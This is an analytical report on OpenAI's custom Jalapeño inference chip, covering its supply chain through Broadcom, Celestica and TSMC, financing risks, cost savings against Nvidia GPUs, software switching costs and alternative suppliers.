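Google's position has become more like Nvidia's, because other companies can use its TPUs if Google needs fewer than it planned. Anthropic ordered another $11 billion of TPU racks a quarter after its $10 billion order, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. In February 2026 Meta agreed to use TPUs through Google's cloud, and it was reportedly also discussing buying millions of them for its own data centers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

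Only OpenAI uses Jalapeño, so the chips' owner could lose most of the purchase price if OpenAI stopped paying. Broadcom may take on part of that risk. Tan told investors in September that the company was considering "residual value guarantees" for two AI labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). From the context, these were OpenAI and Anthropic.

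A residual value guarantee protects investors if leased equipment is worth less than expected when the lease ends. Suppose investors buy $10 billion of chips and lease them to OpenAI for four years, and Broadcom guarantees that the chips will then sell for $2 billion. If they sell for only $500 million, Broadcom pays the $1.5 billion difference. Accountants call the guarantee a contingent liability because Broadcom owes nothing if the chips sell for at least $2 billion. Such a guarantee would be riskier for Jalapeño than for TPUs, because used TPUs would have more potential buyers.

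Celestica may face little of this risk. On Celestica's July call, chief executive Rob Mionis named OpenAI as the customer for a custom rack program. He said Celestica would deliver the first racks later in 2026 and start mass production in 2027, according to AllMind. He also described the OpenAI and AMD rack programs as "several billion-dollar opportunities" in 2027.

That amount may mean that the customer, rather than Celestica, buys the chips. If the customer supplies the accelerators and Celestica charges an assumed $1 million per pair of racks, revenue of $3 billion to $5 billion would correspond to 3,000 to 5,000 pairs, or about 500 to 800 megawatts. If Celestica buys the accelerators itself and charges $3.2 million per pair, the same revenue would correspond to only 150 to 250 megawatts. Broadcom has committed to 1.3 gigawatts of chips in 2027, which is closer to the first case. The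 evidence is weak because Mionis gave no exact figure and many racks may slip into 2028.

### What OpenAI gains and loses by sharing suppliers

Broadcom had six major custom-chip customers in early 2026, according to Barchart's *5 must read analyst questions from broadcoms q4 earnings call*. Their orders help fund network circuits and packaging skills that OpenAI can use without bearing the full cost. Similarly, Celestica has already built liquid-cooled racks and high-voltage power systems through its work for Google, which spares OpenAI some of the cost of early mistakes.

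Sharing also puts OpenAI in competition with larger customers, above all Anthropic. In March, Tan expected Anthropic to take more than 3 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE. By September he expected 5 gigawatts, and possibly 10 more in 2028, CRN reports. His 2027 forecast for OpenAI went from "over a gigawatt" to 1.3 gigawatts over the same period. The increase in his 2027 forecast for Anthropic was probably larger than the entire 1.3 gigawatts he expected for OpenAI.

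Broadcom's contractual commitment gives OpenAI some protection if supplies run short. But Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and 2028, so Broadcom may have reason to favor Anthropic in a shortage. There is no report that Broadcom has moved wafers between the two companies.

Celestica makes hardware for two of OpenAI's alternatives to Nvidia, Jalapeño and AMD's GPUs. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to I-Connect007's *Celestica, AMD Announce Collaboration to Advance the Next Era of AI*. If OpenAI receives them in AMD's Helios racks, whose switches Celestica makes, a problem at Celestica could delay both those racks and Jalapeño's. Mionis expects both programs to bring in billions of dollars in 2027, so they will probably need Celestica's engineers and test equipment at the same time.

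### What OpenAI saves by not buying from Nvidia

Tan argues that the leading AI developers need their own chips because they are turning into hyperscalers "in their own right." According to CRN, he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to run their own data centers and sell access to their models directly, as Google does. He says companies of that size want hardware built for their own work, and that a chip co-developed for one company's models "will outperform any GPU."

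A standard accelerator often fits a model imperfectly. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* explains that it may have slightly too much memory, which wastes money, or slightly too little. But SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño also does well on other developers' models, which weakens Tan's explanation. Most of Jalapeño's advantage seems to come from leaving out features needed only for training. Nvidia could also build an inference-only chip, and in December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, which specializes in them.

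Price is a stronger argument. Nvidia's gross margin was about 73% in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a product that cost Nvidia $27 to make sold for about $100. OpenAI can avoid only part of that markup, because Broadcom charges one too. At the 68% gross margin of Broadcom's semiconductor business in late 2025, the same product would sell for $84. Broadcom's margin on custom chips is lower than on its other products. If it were 50%, the price would be $54.

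The saving appears similar per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that Nvidia's products account for about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. Jalapeño's chips reportedly cost about $14 billion per gigawatt. At $1 million per pair, Celestica's work and other parts would add about $6 billion, for a total of $20 billion, 43% less than Nvidia's. This is close to Tan's claim that Jalapeño can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. However, the estimate combines a press report with an assumed rack price, and the two totals may not cover exactly the same equipment.

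Developing the chip costs little by comparison. The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers* cites industry sources who put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. If OpenAI saves $15 billion per gigawatt, it would recover that sum within the first 35 megawatts. The software, the permanent engineering team and later generations of the chip cost extra, but the savings on 1.3 gigawatts should easily cover those too. A company that needed only a few thousand accelerators would lose money on the same project.

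Having its own chip can also help OpenAI bargain. If it spent $20 billion on GPUs, a 5% discount would save $1 billion, twice the chip's reported design cost, even if it never built a Jalapeño rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that the mere possibility of switching to Google's TPUs had already saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia hardware. Nvidia hasn't confirmed such a discount, and it has less reason to offer one while other customers are waiting to buy.

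In *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, Peddie describes the chip as a credible internal option that competitors now have to beat. He thinks it could change who earns the profit in AI hardware. But the margin figures above suggest that a good part of that profit would move from Nvidia to Broadcom.

### Software and the cost of switching

Nvidia's customers also depend on its programming system, CUDA. Engineers have spent years writing CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a particular chip. A new accelerator needs its own kernels, and even a fast chip is of little use if they run slowly.

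OpenAI has used its own models to write many of Jalapeño's kernels. According to Peddie, OpenAI's coding system, Codex, took less than two months to produce fast kernels for models that the company had not originally planned to run on the chip, and it did so without help from kernel engineers. Some of these kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by people. If Codex does as well with new models, OpenAI could move work between Nvidia's chips and its own more easily than earlier chip designers could.

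Lowering the cost of writing kernels would also help other companies. A cloud company could use the same method to move its software to AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs, so OpenAI's advantage over other buyers might not last long.

### Why OpenAI will still need Nvidia

Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so Axios concludes that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others. A GPU shortage would delay OpenAI's next model even if the company had plenty of Jalapeño chips to run the current one.

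Jalapeño, an inference chip, could free Nvidia GPUs for training by taking over ChatGPT traffic that now runs on them. This works only if the GPUs are recent enough and close enough together to train a large model. GPUs spread over many small sites are much less useful for that.

Google's first TPU handled only inference. The second generation, announced in 2017, could also train models, and Google now trains its main models on TPUs. OpenAI is considering training for its later chips and could make the same transition, but it took Google several generations.

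Meta is a less encouraging example. It had been developing MTIA for years when it agreed to rent TPUs from Google. In February, SiliconANGLE relayed reports that Meta's next chip would be optimized for training. The MTIA chip Tan discussed in September was for inference and recommendations, such as choosing which posts to show a user. Microsoft has also kept buying large numbers of GPUs, although it introduced its own Maia 200 chip in January 2026 and planned to run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on it.

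Jalapeño will probably provide only a minority of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2027, with Nvidia, AMD and others providing the rest, because OpenAI is expanding so quickly. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. The 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño capacity planned for 2027 is about two-thirds of that.

Anthropic also seems to expect to use both its own chips and other companies'. It confirmed in August 2026 that it was building a team to design its own chips, and said it would continue to use hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to The Standard. It gave no timeline. OpenAI needed about 16 months from its first hires to tape-out and planned its first deployment about a year later. At the same pace, Anthropic's chip would reach data centers around the end of 2028.

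### The suppliers that OpenAI and Nvidia share

Jalapeño can replace some of the GPUs OpenAI buys, but OpenAI still competes with Nvidia for the same inputs. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin both use TSMC's 3 nm process and HBM4 memory, and TSMC probably packages both. Switching to a custom chip doesn't increase the supply of manufacturing capacity, packaging or memory when any of them is short.

Jalapeño can give OpenAI a larger share of TSMC's wafers. A buyer of Nvidia GPUs depends on how many wafers Nvidia gets and how Nvidia divides its chips among customers. With Jalapeño, OpenAI can also draw on Broadcom's allocation. Having two sources of chips helps if one supplier makes a design mistake or favors another buyer. TSMC benefits too, because it would rather not depend too heavily on Nvidia.

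Having two suppliers doesn't protect OpenAI from a problem at TSMC. In January 2025 an earthquake in southern Taiwan damaged wafers in production and cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million). A longer interruption in Tainan would stop production of Jalapeño and many of the chips OpenAI might buy instead. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have the same weakness.

Jalapeño also creates a new dependence on Broadcom, which lays out and delivers the chip, makes the network switches and is arranging loans to pay for the chip. OpenAI can buy a competing GPU from AMD, but no other company can currently supply Jalapeño. If Broadcom raised its price for the second generation, OpenAI would have to pay it, delay the chip or start again with another partner.

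OpenAI has some leverage over Broadcom. It owns the architecture and has its own engineers, so it could take a later chip to Marvell or MediaTek. The network uses Ethernet, which other companies' switches also support. A new partner would still have to replace any Broadcom-owned circuits, including the links to memory and the network, and test the whole chip again. Before work on a new generation begins, OpenAI could credibly threaten to leave, but once the layout is underway, leaving would delay the chip by a year or more.

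Google may soon show how well splitting a chip program between design partners works. Morningstar's *Broadcom* discusses rumors that MediaTek will take part of the TPU program, and says Morningstar had expected Google to add a second source. AllMind also mentions reports of a partnership between Google and Marvell. Broadcom still expects to deliver tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year, so a second design partner has not replaced it. Google can split the work because it buys enough chips to support two large projects. OpenAI would find that harder with a single chip and 1.3 gigawatts.

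### Will OpenAI sell Jalapeño to others?

OpenAI has no plans to offer Jalapeño outside the company, because it needs so many of the chips itself. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that OpenAI had not ruled out wider use but expected to have its "hands full" for a long time.

Jalapeño's design would allow OpenAI to sell the chip to others. At launch, OpenAI described it as built for language models "across the industry", and it already runs several that OpenAI didn't make. To sell it, OpenAI would also need to provide documentation, customer support and software that outside engineers could use without OpenAI's help.

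OpenAI might gain revenue by selling Jalapeño to other companies, as Google hopes to do with its TPU. Google used the TPU only internally for several years, then rented it through its cloud, and now wants to sell it to companies for their own data centers. According to SiliconANGLE, Google believes these sales could bring in as much as 10% of Nvidia's data center revenue within a few years. Outside buyers would also create a resale market for Jalapeño, which could make lenders more willing to accept the chips as collateral.

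Selling the chips makes little sense during a shortage, however. Tan estimates that a gigawatt of them would bring in $30 billion of revenue a year, about twice their reported cost, so OpenAI would usually do better to keep them. If demand for ChatGPT fell short of forecasts, renting out spare capacity would be a simpler first step.

### A second foundry

Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC for advanced chips. Moving a design to either would be slow, because engineers would have to repeat most of the physical design and Broadcom would have to rework its analog circuits.

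In 2015, Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9, the processor in that year's iPhone. Samsung's version measured 96 square millimeters and TSMC's about 105. Apple said battery life differed by only 2–3% in normal use, so using two foundries worked technically. But Apple chose TSMC alone to make its next iPhone processor.

Nvidia also moved its gaming GPUs from TSMC to Samsung in 2020, but it returned to TSMC for the next generation in 2022. The largest recent commitment to Samsung is Tesla's $16.5 billion contract, agreed in July 2025, for Samsung to make Tesla's AI6 chip in Texas. Volume production has not yet begun.

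Intel has had less success than Samsung as an alternative to TSMC. Microsoft said in 2024 that it planned to have a chip made on Intel's 18A process, but it chose TSMC for Maia 200. Samsung looks like the more likely partner for OpenAI, since the two companies are already discussing next-generation chips. A second foundry could help with a later generation but would come too late for the Jalapeño chips planned for 2027.

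### Other packagers, another rack builder and direct orders

Packaging is easier to spread among companies than fabrication. TSMC agreed in October 2024 to work with Amkor on advanced packaging in Arizona, but Amkor doesn't expect its new plant there to start production until 2028. Broadcom's Singapore plant should help sooner. In December 2025 Broadcom saw no obvious bottleneck in 2 nm and 3 nm wafers, according to StatementDog, but by September 2026 Tan was telling investors that demand exceeded supply.

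A second rack builder would probably be the quickest supplier to add. Google reportedly uses both Celestica and Taiwanese manufacturers, and its purchases from Celestica have kept growing. But using several builders doesn't fix a faulty design. Nvidia's first GB200 racks had overheating and coolant leaks in late 2024 and early 2025, even though several companies were building them.

OpenAI would also have to teach another manufacturer to build a rack that Celestica helped design. AllMind argues that once a large customer chooses a manufacturer for a custom platform, the work tends to stay there for several generations. Celestica has reason to want this, and Evertiq reports that the company expects a higher operating margin in 2027 even as it adds factories. A second manufacturer might get OpenAI a better price and more racks.

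OpenAI could also follow Amazon and deal with TSMC directly. That would save some of Broadcom's markup and let OpenAI negotiate its own share of TSMC's wafers. But OpenAI would need many more layout and packaging engineers, and it would lose the bargaining power that comes with Broadcom's other orders. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in December 2025 that customers talk about making chips on their own but find it hard in practice. He has an interest in saying so, though OpenAI's decision to hire Broadcom suggests he was right about a first chip.

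None of these changes would produce more memory. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would still supply the HBM4, whichever company made the die or built the rack, and they also sell to Nvidia. Ordinary server memory can also hold up deployment, because OpenAI can't use a Jalapeño tray until its host has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM. CRN reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers (probably meaning memory outside its chip packages), but that the shortage can still delay customers' deployment of Broadcom products.
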